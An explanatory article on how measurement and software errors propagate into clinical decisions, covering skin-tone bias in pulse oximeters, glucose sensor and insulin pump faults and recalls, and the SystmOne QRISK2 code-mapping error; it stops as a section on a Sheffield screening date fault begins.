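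False alarms, unlike missed cases, became rarer as skin got darker, so patients with light skin are more likely to get oxygen or a hospital visit they don't need. The rate of missed cases also depended heavily on the device. The worst oximeter missed more cases in light skin (27%) than the best one did in dark skin (8%).

These percentages may not apply to people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, and Martin and colleagues cite evidence that this increases the bias from skin tone. They did not test the more expensive oximeters used with hospital monitors. Only 95 of the blood samples had a saturation below 88%, so the estimates for severe hypoxaemia (very low blood oxygen) are rough.

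### Why the overall accuracy figure hides the problem

Regulators have mostly judged oximeters by a single number, the root mean square error. It combines bias with scatter:

overall error = √(bias² + scatter²)

An invented oximeter shows what this number can conceal. Suppose its scatter has a standard deviation of 2.5 points for everyone, and that it reads 0.75 points too low for patients with light skin and 0.75 too high for patients with dark skin. The difference of 1.5 points is the largest that the NHS study found. If the errors follow a bell curve, and ignoring rounding:

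| | Light skin | Dark skin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Overall error | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| True saturation 92%, reading above 94% | 14% | 31% |
| True saturation 96%, reading 94% or below | 31% | 14% |

The overall error is the same in both groups because squaring removes the sign of the bias. But the device misses more than twice as many cases in people with dark skin, and it raises more than twice as many false alarms in people with light skin.

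The real data had the same pattern. The overall error was mostly scatter and showed no consistent relationship with skin tone on the five devices. Different alarm thresholds for the two groups would not have fixed everything, because the oximeters' ability to separate patients with low oxygen from the rest, measured across all possible thresholds, also tended to be worse in darker skin.

### Studies that found a small effect or none

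Results from a San Francisco intensive care unit look milder. *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) summarises the EquiOx study, which compared 1,760 oximeter readings from 631 patients with blood samples taken at the same time. The median reading was 1.7 points too low, which is the safer direction, and the adjusted difference between dark and light skin was only 0.5 points. But 20% of readings were too high, and those were more common in patients with dark skin, poor circulation or low oxygen. The overall error was 3.9%, above the 3% limit in the FDA's 2013 guidance. Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, told the American College of Cardiology that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers of validation studies.

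Manufacturers have reported better results. The 2024 review by Martin and colleagues includes two industry-funded analyses of old laboratory data, one from Medtronic and one from Masimo, covering 221 healthy volunteers in total. Neither found that bias differed by skin tone. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of this kind, lists the main limitation, which is that healthy volunteers don't have the anaemia and poor circulation that interfere with oximeter readings in hospital.

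Masimo has since tested its oximeters on intensive care patients in a trial called INSPIRE. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports results from the first 50 of a planned 502 patients. The overall error was 1.47%, with no meaningful difference between light and dark skin, even though the patients had poor circulation in nearly 40% of samples. No patient had occult hypoxaemia, in which the blood is dangerously low in oxygen but the reading looks acceptable. By the rule of three, zero cases in 50 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as 6%, and with a higher rate among patients with dark skin, who were only some of the 50.

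Some independent studies have also found no inaccuracy related to skin tone, including nine of the 18 prospective clinical studies in the 2024 review. But several of those nine had little chance of finding any. The largest, with 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand, had only one participant in its dark-skinned group. Another enrolled 100 patients with dark skin, but most of their saturations were above 95%, where the bias tends to be small. In laboratory data on three fairly modern oximeters, the average over-reading for dark skin grew from 0.2 points at saturations of 90–100% to 2.0 points at 70–80%.

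I think differences between oximeters best explain the conflict. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) compared 34 of them in healthy adults at saturations from 70% to 100%, and only 11 had a more positive bias in dark skin than in light skin. A manufacturer can therefore be right that its device has no meaningful bias, but a hospital can't assume the same of the other brands it stocks.

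### A correct NEWS2 score from a wrong reading

Suppose a man on a general ward has a true saturation of 91% while breathing air, and all his other observations are normal. On the ordinary oxygen scale of NEWS2, 91% scores 3 points, which for a single observation calls for an urgent review by a clinician and new observations at least every hour. But his oximeter displays 94%, which scores 1 point. With a total of 1, his next observations may be four to six hours away.

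The software has applied the formula correctly to a wrong oxygen reading from the clip, so a check against the published chart would find no error.

An error of 3 percentage points is larger than the average effect of skin tone, so random scatter also raised this patient's reading. But an error of one percentage point is enough to cancel the urgent review, because a reading of 92% adds only 2 points to the score. With the invented oximeter above, a true 91% appears as 92% or more in 24% of readings for light skin and 46% for dark skin. Oxygen points also count towards the total score, so the same error can delay antibiotics for a patient with suspected sepsis.

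NEWS2 is designed for oximeter readings, not blood samples, so its cut-offs already allow for an error that all patients share, but they can't allow for one that varies with skin color. Even when the oximeter reads too high, a patient short of oxygen will often breathe faster, which also raises the score, and a nurse may notice that the patient looks ill.

There is little direct evidence on how the error passes into severity scores or trained models. Chan and colleagues cite research linking inaccurate readings with less supplemental oxygen, later COVID treatment, and higher rates of organ dysfunction and death, but these links don't show how much of the harm came through a score or a model.

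For trained models, the risk depends partly on what developers train them to predict. If a model predicts deaths, the false readings make one of its inputs less accurate, and testers could detect the effect by comparing how often it misses deaths across skin tones. If it predicts "saturation below 90%" as recorded by the same oximeters, patients whose low saturation the oximeter missed count as healthy in both the training and test data, so the model could miss them too and still get an excellent test result. Testers would rarely find this problem using hospital records. None of the 18 retrospective studies in the 2024 review measured skin tone; they relied on ethnicity.

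### Whether software can correct the reading

R depends on at least two unknown quantities, saturation and pigment, so software that receives only R can't distinguish a well-oxygenated patient with light skin from a less well-oxygenated one with dark skin. Chan and colleagues added a melanin term to the calibration curve, which greatly reduced the bias in their simulations, but the corrected curve requires a melanin value as well as R. They also cite an earlier correction, based on measured skin colour, that reduced errors for people with darker skin but increased them for others.

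The oximeter's own sensor might be able to estimate skin tone, without a separate instrument. It already measures the total brightness of each colour, and more wavelengths would provide more information, although finger thickness and the position of the clip also affect brightness. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for Nell-EQ, a signal processor for its Nellcor oximeters designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. A good test would be an independent comparison of its readings with blood samples from patients with dark skin and low oxygen saturations.

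A program that calculates NEWS2 is worse placed to correct the reading, because it often receives the percentage without the oximeter's make or the patient's skin tone. The right correction depends on both, as well as on the saturation. Recorded race would be a crude substitute for skin tone, which varies widely within any racial group, and race terms in kidney formulas have caused harm. The program could reasonably mark readings near a cut-off as uncertain and suggest a blood sample.

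For the same reasons, Martin and colleagues conclude that no single correction rule for clinicians is possible. They recommend giving more weight to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin. Comparing readings over time cancels a constant bias, but this bias grows as saturation falls, so the display will somewhat understate a real drop.

### What an oximeter has to pass

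The current international (ISO) standard, from 2017, requires tests on only 10 people, has no requirement on skin tone and judges accuracy only by the overall error. British regulators expect compliance but do not require it. The FDA's 2013 guidance is stricter about the error and recommends that people with dark skin make up at least 15% of the test group. Manufacturers have not always followed this guidance, or have not always reported publicly that they did. Sleep Review reports an analysis that found a term for race, ethnicity or skin colour in only 25% of FDA clearance summaries since 2016.

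Even a test that appears to follow the 2013 guidance may include few people with really dark skin. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) found that the tests of all 11 devices had enough participants with dark skin for the guidance when they judged skin type by eye, but nine did not when they used a measured colour angle.

The FDA's draft guidance *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) recommends testing on at least 150 healthy people, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and collecting at least 3,000 pairs of readings and blood samples. The overall error would have to be below 3%, and the difference in bias between skin-tone groups below 1.5 points at saturations above 85% and below 3.5 points from 70% to 85%. Manufacturers would have to show with statistical confidence that they meet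 these limits, so an average within them is not enough. The draft also includes sample label warnings, one of which states that a reading of 90% may mean a true value anywhere from 87% to 93%.

*Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* applied the old and the expected new rules to the same 34 devices, with groups of 24 volunteers:

| Rules | What they limit | Devices that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
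| ISO, 2017 | overall error, up to 4% | 28 of 34 |
| FDA, 2013 | overall error, up to 3% | 22 of 34 |
| ISO, anticipated | overall error and skin-tone difference | 21 of 34 |
| FDA, anticipated | overall error and skin-tone difference | 1 of 34 |

The last row makes the devices look worse than they probably are. With 24 people, each estimate is so uncertain that it is hard to show that even a fairly unbiased oximeter meets the limit. More devices passed with larger groups. For 18 of the 34 devices, the result also depended on which volunteers the researchers happened to include.

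Martin and colleagues consider the FDA draft's limit too loose because it would allow a difference of nearly 1.5 points, and differences of about that size came with large gaps in missed cases in their study. According to RAPS, the device makers' association MDMA said many of the draft's recommendations lacked a scientific or statistical rationale, and asked the FDA to withdraw it and work on the ISO standard instead. Both complaints may be partly right, because the draft requires a lot of evidence for a limit that still allows a clinically important difference. A limit on missed cases near the usual treatment thresholds would be closer to what patients need, though it would require many more measurements at those saturations.

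The draft would also leave many existing devices in use. It recommends that manufacturers re-examine oximeters already on the market, and the FDA plans to list online those labeled as performing equally well across skin tones, according to MedTech Dive. The draft covers only oximeters intended for medical purposes.

Almost two years later, the guidance is still not final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed oximeters only as "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FDA moved the final version up to its second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which it publishes if it has the resources. Until the final version is out, the 2013 guidance stays in place, and a hospital that wants to know how an oximeter performs on dark skin has to ask the manufacturer for the data.

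## Glucose sensors and pumps that set insulin doses

When a pulse oximeter reads too high, a nurse or the patient still decides how to act on the reading. A glucose sensor can send its reading straight to an insulin pump, which changes the dose within minutes, often while the patient is asleep.

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body's cells take up glucose, a sugar, from the blood. They have to replace it day and night. Many hours with too little insulin can cause ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acids called ketones. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose within an hour or two to a level that causes seizures or coma. Patients usually aim to keep their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L), and trials report time in range, the share of the day they spend within those limits.

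### Sensor, controller and pump

The sensor has a thin filament under the skin that measures glucose in the fluid between the cells, where the level lags behind that in the blood by several minutes. The sensor sends each reading by radio to the controller, a program in the pump or on a phone that calculates how much insulin to give. The pump delivers the insulin under the skin, either as a slow background flow or as a larger single dose called a bolus.

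*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of automation from the user's point of view. Early systems only stopped the insulin when they predicted low glucose. Hybrid closed loops, the usual kind today, also add insulin when glucose is high, but the user still has to enter meals and exercise. Some newer systems can handle meals the user hasn't entered. Most controllers are sets of equations whose settings adapt to the patient. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that neural networks, which are narrow trained models, are now in phase 3 trials.

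### The formula for a meal dose

In a hybrid system, the user enters the carbohydrate in a meal and a calculator suggests the bolus:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (glucose − target) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor is the drop in glucose, in mg/dL, that one unit causes. Active insulin is what remains from earlier doses, and subtracting it keeps insulin from building up. The ratio and the factor differ from patient to patient.

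Suppose a woman is about to eat 60 g of carbohydrate. Her ratio is 10, her correction factor is 40 and her target is 110 mg/dL. The sensor reads 250, and 1 unit is still active:

60 ÷ 10 + (250 − 110) ÷ 40 − 1 = 6 + 3.5 − 1 = 8.5 units

If the reading is right, her glucose should settle near 110 a few hours after the meal. If her true glucose was only 150, she needed 6 units. The 2.5 excess units would lower her glucose by a further 100 mg/dL, to about 10, which is a lethal level. An error of the same size in the other direction has a much milder result:

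| Sensor reading | True glucose | Dose given | Dose needed | Glucose afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 250 | 8.5 units | 8.5 units | 110 |
| 250 | 150 | 8.5 units | 6 units | 10 |
| 150 | 250 | 6 units | 8.5 units | 210 |

The real outcome of the false high would probably be less extreme than the calculated one. As glucose falls, the liver releases some of its stored glucose, and the woman may feel shaky and eat something. But she can't remove insulin already under her skin, and if she is asleep she may not notice the symptoms.

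A single reading that is too low leaves her at 210, which she can correct at the next meal. Readings that stay too low for many hours are dangerous because she keeps taking too little insulin. She may also treat a low that isn't there. With her settings, 10 g of sugar raises glucose by 40 mg/dL, so 20 g taken for a false alarm adds 80.

The carbohydrate estimate is also a weak input. If the meal contained 40 g instead of the estimated 60 g, the dose would be 2 units too large and her glucose would end up near 30, even with a perfect sensor reading. Estimating carbohydrate by eye to within 20 g is hard, which is one reason developers want to remove this step.

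### A missing decimal point

A pump can deliver the wrong dose even when the formula and all its inputs are right. Omnipod 5 is a tubeless automated insulin pump that some users control from an Android phone. In November 2023 its maker, Insulet, began recalling the Android app because the app ignored a decimal point typed as the first character. According to the FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*, a user who entered ".2" units would see 2 on the screen, and ".20" could become 20. The pump could then deliver 10 to 100 times the intended dose. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths. The FDA's recall database lists software design as the cause.

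The wrong number appeared on the calculator screen and again on a confirmation screen, so users had two chances to catch it. Few injuries were reported, so most users probably typed the zero or noticed the mistake, though such reports are rarely complete. Insulet released a corrected version on 7 December, and from 20 December the app stopped working until the user installed the update.

Doses below one unit are common in small children, and the system is meant for people aged two and over. If one unit lowers a toddler's glucose by 150 mg/dL, a dose of 2 units instead of 0.2 would lower it by an extra 270 mg/dL. A maximum dose of, say, 10 units would have blocked the 20-unit error but not the 2-unit error.

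Similar faults, none of which involved a difficult calculation, later appeared in the iPhone version. In May 2025 Insulet warned users that the app did not recognise a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1, according to another FDA record. A further FDA record describes a digit appearing twice if the user typed it while magnifying the entry field, which would turn 5 units into 55.

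### How a controller predicts glucose

Insulin delivered under the skin takes about an hour to reach its full effect, so a controller has to act on a forecast. If glucose is 120 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL every minute, it would reach 60 in half an hour at that rate, so the controller would stop the background insulin now. Real controllers also account for insulin that is still active and any meal the user has entered.

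CamAPS FX, an app from the Cambridge company CamDiab, also learns from the patient's past. Its developer Roman Hovorka explains in NIHR Cambridge BRC's *Artificial pancreas proves ‘life-changing’ for very young children with type 1 diabetes* (2022) that it learns how much insulin a child needs each day and how that need changes from hour to hour. It starts with only the patient's weight and total daily insulin. The app then revises the insulin flow every 8 to 12 minutes, with a default glucose target of 104 mg/dL, according to *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* from the diabetes news service Close Concerns.

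Frequent small doses protect against brief errors in glucose readings. A controller gives a fraction of a unit of insulin and gets a new reading before giving more, whereas a bolus of 8.5 units depends on one reading. OpenAPS, an open-source algorithm that people with diabetes first wrote for their own use, delivers several tiny boluses while cutting the background flow of insulin. If glucose stops rising, the algorithm has little excess insulin to make up for.

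Giving insulin in small doses doesn't protect against a constant sensor bias. If a sensor always reads 50 mg/dL too high, a controller with a target of 104 will steer true glucose toward 54, and trials count anything below 54 as a serious low. If the sensor always reads 50 too low, true glucose will stay near 154, which is still within the usual range. But a sensor stuck at 60 could lead the controller to withhold insulin for hours.

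### Safeguards and their own failures

Makers build in several limits. The simplest is a cap on how much insulin the controller can give. A low cap reduces the harm from a false high reading but leaves a real high untreated for longer. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that some clinicians raise the cap on background insulin in the twiist system so that the system can correct high glucose quickly.

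Controllers also suspend insulin when glucose is low or falling toward a low level. This prevents many lows, but it has no effect on a large bolus that the patient has already taken.

Checks on the sensor signal can reject missing, noisy or impossibly fast-changing readings. They can't easily detect a steady offset, because each wrong reading agrees with the one before. The code that handles bad data can also have faults. The FDA recorded one in Control-IQ+, the controller in Tandem Diabetes Care pumps. If the sensor lost its connection while glucose was above 255 mg/dL, the software could miscalculate the trend across the gap and deliver too much or too little insulin. PlainRecalls (2025), a site that republishes FDA records, lists another Control-IQ+ defect, affecting 122,958 units, that could trigger an unexpected automatic bolus with one type of sensor.

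Some systems switch to a limited or manual mode when the data are too poor or glucose stays high, and the user has to take over. When an AED does not analyse a noisy signal, the delay is usually a few seconds, but a pump that stops controlling the dose overnight may leave a sleeping patient without proper treatment until morning. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reviews a trial of a fully automatic system in 26 people on dialysis. The only episode of severe low blood glucose during the closed-loop period happened while the algorithm was not running.

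An insulin pump that stops when it detects a fault can harm its user. Tandem's Mobi pump checks for blockages in the flow of insulin, and some units report a blockage when there is none. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. By 28 October 2026 Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with these false alarms, according to Newsroom America (2026). The FDA gave the recall its most serious classification. Mobi software can also wrongly detect a motor failure, and the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* advises users to keep a backup method of giving insulin ready.

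### Trials of hybrid systems

Despite these faults, patients in randomised trials have generally done better with a controller than without one. *Tubeless automated insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in children and adults* (Wilmot, Beltrand and colleagues, 2026) reports the RADIANT trial, which enrolled 188 people aged 4 to 70 who had poorly controlled type 1 diabetes and injected insulin by hand. All of them already wore a sensor, so the trial tested the automatic pump, not the value of having readings. After 13 weeks, average HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 7.2% in the pump group and from 8.1% to 8.0% in the injection group.

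Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis. But with only 125 pump users, each of these events could still affect up to 2.4% of users every 13 weeks, by the rule of three. Insulet, which makes the pump, paid for the trial.

Very young children are harder to treat because they need tiny doses and can't always explain how they feel. *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (2026) compared a Medtronic system's automatic mode with a manual mode that still stopped insulin before predicted low blood sugar. Time in range and HbA1c were better in automatic mode. No child had a severe low, but one had ketoacidosis in automatic mode, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device. Medtronic funded the trial.

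The gains look larger in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, a meta-analysis, pooled ten studies and found 22 percentage points more time in range than with conventional treatment, or over five hours a day. The effect varied a lot between trials. The dialysis patients spent 52.8% of the time in range with the closed loop and 37.7% without it. They also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL with the closed loop, so the improvement didn't come from lowering everyone's glucose.

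### Systems that don't need to know about meals

"Fully closed loop" has no settled meaning. Some researchers use it for systems in which the user doesn't enter meals, while others reserve it for systems that need no input at all. Companies have mostly used the looser meaning. Diabeloop (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared its DBLG2 system in December 2025 with optional meal entry. A month later, CamDiab's *Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm* (2026) announced European approval for a mode that the company now sells as CamAPS Liberty. The user turns it on in the app. It is not for pregnant women or children under 13, according to mylife Diabetes Care's *The first fully closed-loop feature*.

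*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports CLOSE IT, the longest randomised test of this approach so far. For 12 weeks, all participants entered their meals into a system running the open-source OpenAPS algorithm. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 people to stop entering meals and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. Time in range at the end was 66% without meal entry and 69% with it. After adjustment for starting values, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without meal entry, with a confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Not entering meals could therefore add as much as an hour and a half a day outside the range.

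| Study | Participants | Time in range, meals entered | Time in range, no meals entered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 73 adults, randomised | 69% | 66% |
| MiniMed Vivera trial | 24 adults, three weeks in each mode | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Diabeloop user data | subgroups of 2,335 adults, not randomised | 72.5% | 67% |

The Vivera figures Bellini reports come from the first human trial of a new MiniMed algorithm. Participants already spent about 83% of their time in range with an older system, so people whose diabetes is less well controlled may get different results. The Diabeloop row compares users who entered three or more meals a day with those who entered fewer than one. The two groups probably differed in other ways, and the company also reports large differences between individuals.

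None of these studies found a clear increase in low glucose. Participants in the Vivera trial spent no more than 0.3% of their time below 54 mg/dL, whether or not they entered their meals. A controller that doesn't receive meal entries responds only after glucose rises, so it tends to give insulin late, and the usual failure is high glucose after eating. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, seventeen adults ate a standard meal without a bolus while an ordinary version of CamAPS FX controlled their insulin. They had few lows during the eight-hour test, but they were in range only 40% of the time with standard insulin and 49% with a faster type, a difference that could be due to chance.

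In October 2026 a group led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D published criteria for calling a system fully closed loop. According to Isaacs's summary, the system must work without requiring patients to enter meals or activity, and their glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. For the lowest of three classes, glucose must also be between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, which roughly corresponds to 70% of the time in the usual range. By that conversion, the Vivera result without meal entry would pass and the CLOSE IT result would fall slightly short. The top class requires more than 90% of the time in the tighter range, far above any result in the table.

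The criteria also give equal weight to whether patients feel less burdened. That seems fair, because losing a few percentage points of time in range may be worthwhile for someone who often forgets to enter meals anyway, though it wouldn't be for someone who enters them reliably and doesn't mind.

### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recalls

All of these systems depend on the sensor. On 24 November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings below the true glucose level. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one of several production lines and said it had fixed the cause. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and the company estimated that half had already been used or had expired.

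Abbott said in its public announcement that it had discovered the problem through internal testing, but in its notice to customers, *Urgent Medical Device Correction*, it mentioned reports from users who had received false low readings. Both accounts may be true, since complaints often prompt laboratory tests.

By then Abbott had received reports worldwide of 736 severe events and, separately, seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. None of the deaths occurred in the United States. By 7 January 2026 there were 860 reported serious injuries and still seven deaths, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. An event counts as "associated" if someone reported it in connection with the fault, whether or not the sensor was shown to have caused it. In February the FDA announced that it had put the recall in its most serious class.

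The rate of harm is also unclear. Of the first 736 events, 57 were in the United States, or about one for every 26,000 sensors if people had worn all 1.5 million that were no longer available. Abbott did not publish the number of affected sensors in other countries or the share of sensors from the line that gave false readings.

Neither Abbott nor the FDA has published how many of the injured people dosed by hand and how many had an automatic pump. The harms they describe mostly followed manual decisions to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. But the recall instructions also cover people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, and mylife Diabetes Care's *Health Canada approves expanded compatibility for mylife Loop with iOS* confirms that the Libre 3 Plus can supply readings to an automatic system. If a reading were falsely low, such a system would reduce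 or stop insulin without waiting for the user to decide. Automatic dosing may therefore have contributed to some of the injuries.

Abbott told users to check with a fingerstick meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms. This is sensible advice, but many people who have had diabetes for years no longer feel when their blood sugar is low, so a reading of 60 mg/dL without symptoms wouldn't seem odd to them.

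In an earlier recall, in July 2024, Abbott withdrew three lots of Libre 3 sensors for the opposite error, because they could read too high. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths. Abbott estimated that fewer than 1% of US users had affected sensors, according to *Abbott issues FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose monitor warning in the United States*. As in the worked example, users might calculate larger correction doses, according to the FDA explanation reproduced by PlainRecalls (2024). PlainRecalls adds that a falsely high reading can hide low glucose.

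Under the formula, a falsely high reading is more dangerous than a falsely low one for a single dose. The injury counts, 860 from low readings and two from high ones, don't show otherwise, because the 2025 recall of sensors that read low involved far more devices.

In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor that measures both glucose and ketones. Ketones rise when the body has too little insulin, so a high ketone reading could show that a "low" glucose reading is false and that the patient needs more insulin, not less. Ketones would be a better check than a second glucose reading from the same filament. But both measurements come from one device, so a manufacturing fault could affect both.

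### Accuracy rules for sensors that control pumps

The FDA has a special class for sensors that send readings to automatic dosing systems. It created the class in 2018 for the Dexcom G6 and published the requirements in the FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). Manufacturers must compare the sensor with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time, across the whole measuring range and the whole period of wear. In adults, the results have to meet these limits:

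| Sensor reading | Within 15% (15 mg/dL for low readings) | Within 40% (40 mg/dL for low readings) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 70 mg/dL | more than 85% of readings | more than 98% |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | more than 70% | more than 99% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | more than 80% | more than 99% |

Over the full range, more than 87% of readings must also be within 20% of the blood value. Each figure is a lower confidence limit.

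If the sensor reads 250 mg/dL and is 15% too high, the true value is 217, and the dose from the formula takes the woman in the example to about 77 instead of 110, which is harmless. If the reading is 40% too high, the true value is 179 and the dose takes her to 39, which is dangerous. The reading in the example, 250 for a true 150, is 67% too high, and the rule allows fewer than one high reading in 100 to be off by more than 40%.

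In the study, the sensor must never read below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, or above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. The rule also limits errors in trends, because controllers use them. No more than 1% of readings may show glucose rising by over 1 mg/dL per minute when it is really falling by over 2, or the reverse. Manufacturers must also show that gaps in the data are too short to stop a connected pump from working as intended, and that common foods and medicines don't distort the readings too much. CLSI's *Performance Metrics for Continuous Interstitial Glucose Monitoring*, a consensus guideline from a laboratory standards body, covers how to assess trends and low-glucose alerts as well as single readings.

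The 1% limit on badly wrong readings doesn't restrict how those errors are distributed among sensors. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, so a 1% error rate could mean about three scattered errors a day for every patient, which a controller can mostly absorb. It could also mean that one sensor in 100 is badly wrong all the time, which might put the patient who wears it in serious danger.

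Trials are too small to rule out the second case. Even if all 300 sensors in a trial work properly, up to 1% of production could still be faulty, which would be 30,000 sensors out of 3 million. Trials before approval can't detect a fault that a production line develops later, so the FDA's rule also requires manufacturers to have controls during production and before release.

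## The heart-risk formula that a records system ran wrongly

The glucose sensor recalls began with wrong measurements, but a risk score can be wrong even when the patient's record contains all the right information. In 2016 British doctors learned that the QRISK2 calculator built into SystmOne, a program from the company TPP that many general practitioners (GPs) use to keep records, had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009. QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs use it to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol.

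The formula itself had a good record. According to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, QRISK2 dates from 2008, its developers updated it every year, and both they and other researchers tested it on independent groups of patients. But Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) point out in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* that the published validation was purely numerical and assumed that all the inputs were correct.

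### What happens when a risk factor goes missing

Scores of this kind usually have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(weighted sum of risk factors)

S is the baseline survival, here the chance that a reference person goes ten years without a heart attack or stroke. Each risk factor adds its weight to the sum. A factor with a hazard ratio of 1.6 multiplies the rate of heart attacks and strokes by 1.6, and its weight is the natural logarithm of 1.6, or 0.47.

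The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from QRISK2. Suppose S is 0.98 and a man's risk factors add up to 1.845:

1 − 0.98^exp(1.845) = 1 − 0.98^6.33 = 12%

NICE recommends offering statins when the risk exceeds 10% and changes in lifestyle haven't helped enough, so he qualifies. Now suppose the program overlooks one of his diagnoses, with a hazard ratio of 1.6. The sum falls to 1.375:

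1 − 0.98^exp(1.375) = 1 − 0.98^3.96 = 7.7%

His GP sees a score below the threshold and doesn't offer the drug. As with the biased HbA1c analysers, the error changes the decision only for people near the threshold, here those with a true risk between 10% and about 15.5%. If the program instead adds a diagnosis that the patient doesn't have, a true risk of 7% becomes 11%, and the GP may prescribe a statin unnecessarily.

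### The fault in SystmOne

GP software stores each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2, while SystmOne used another, CTV3, so the calculator needed a translation between them. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that some clinical codes were missing from the tool before TPP integrated it, and that mistakes in the translation made the problem worse. Presumably, a patient's record could contain a diagnosis under a code that the calculator didn't recognise. The MHRA (2016) confirmed the "code mapping errors" and warned that scores could be too high or too low.

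The QRISK2 equation worked, and the fault was in how the software extracted the inputs from patient records. According to an NHS England letter, reprinted in the GP magazine Pulse's *In full*, scores could be wrong when the software filled in the calculator from the record, or when a practice used the scores to search for patients. The mapping errors had no effect if the GP cleared the form and typed in the details, and they didn't affect the online version of QRISK2.

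NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) says TPP identified the error in April 2016, but not what prompted the discovery. GPs heard about the scale of the problem on 29 April. Pop-up messages had already been warning of possible inaccuracy for some months, GP leaders said, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. TPP disabled the calculator only in May, on the MHRA's instructions. The health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told NHS bodies to pause negotiations on new contracts with TPP, Pulse reported. TPP wrote new code mappings with the MHRA and the NHS's information centre, and the calculator returned in June after what TPP called external validation.

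The number of affected patients depends on how one defines "affected". TPP said 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices, needed their records reviewed. BMJ's *Computer error may have led to incorrect prescribing of statins* (2016) said thousands might have been wrongly prescribed statins or taken off them. The MHRA considered the overall risk low, and TPP expected only a "handful" of patients had crossed a treatment threshold. If that meant five per practice, the total would be 13,000 people. None of these figures measures how many heart attacks and strokes a statin would have prevented.

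### Reviewing seven years of scores

NHS England told GPs to start with patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. The threshold for statins was 20% until 2014, so these patients might have missed treatment even under the old rule.

Calculating a new score could not establish what the old one should have been. Patients had aged, and some had developed new illnesses. Years of taking statins had also lowered patients' cholesterol, one of the formula's inputs, so a new score below 10% didn't prove that the original prescription was a mistake. NHS England's clinical directors suggested that GPs tell such patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and let them choose whether to stay on the drug or try stopping it.

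Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports that about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened the lists of patients sent to them in May. In February 2017 NHS England began paying practices £6.50 per affected patient, using money from TPP. The total for 270,000 patients would be about £1.75 million. Practices had until the end of May to review the records and until the end of October to start any treatment needed. The October deadline was 18 months after TPP found the fault, although the repair had taken only about two months.

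At least one supplier, Ardens, cites the incident when explaining the risks of building a calculator for QRISK3, the successor to QRISK2, into GP record systems. GPs who use a website instead avoid the mapping problem but can make typing errors. Thomas and Thimbleby found in 2016 that the online QRISK calculator accepted a number with two decimal points. The developers later fixed this, but in the 2018 version, pressing "reset" still filled the form with the details of a 64-year-old non-smoker and produced a risk of 12.3%, which a hurried GP could have taken for the patient's own.

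### The Sheffield screening error

The SystmOne errors were small on average and went in both directions, so they were hard to spot from the scores. A date fault at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield should have been much easier to notice, because it began suddenly and made high-risk pregnancies look low-risk. It lasted from the beginning of January 2000 until late May.

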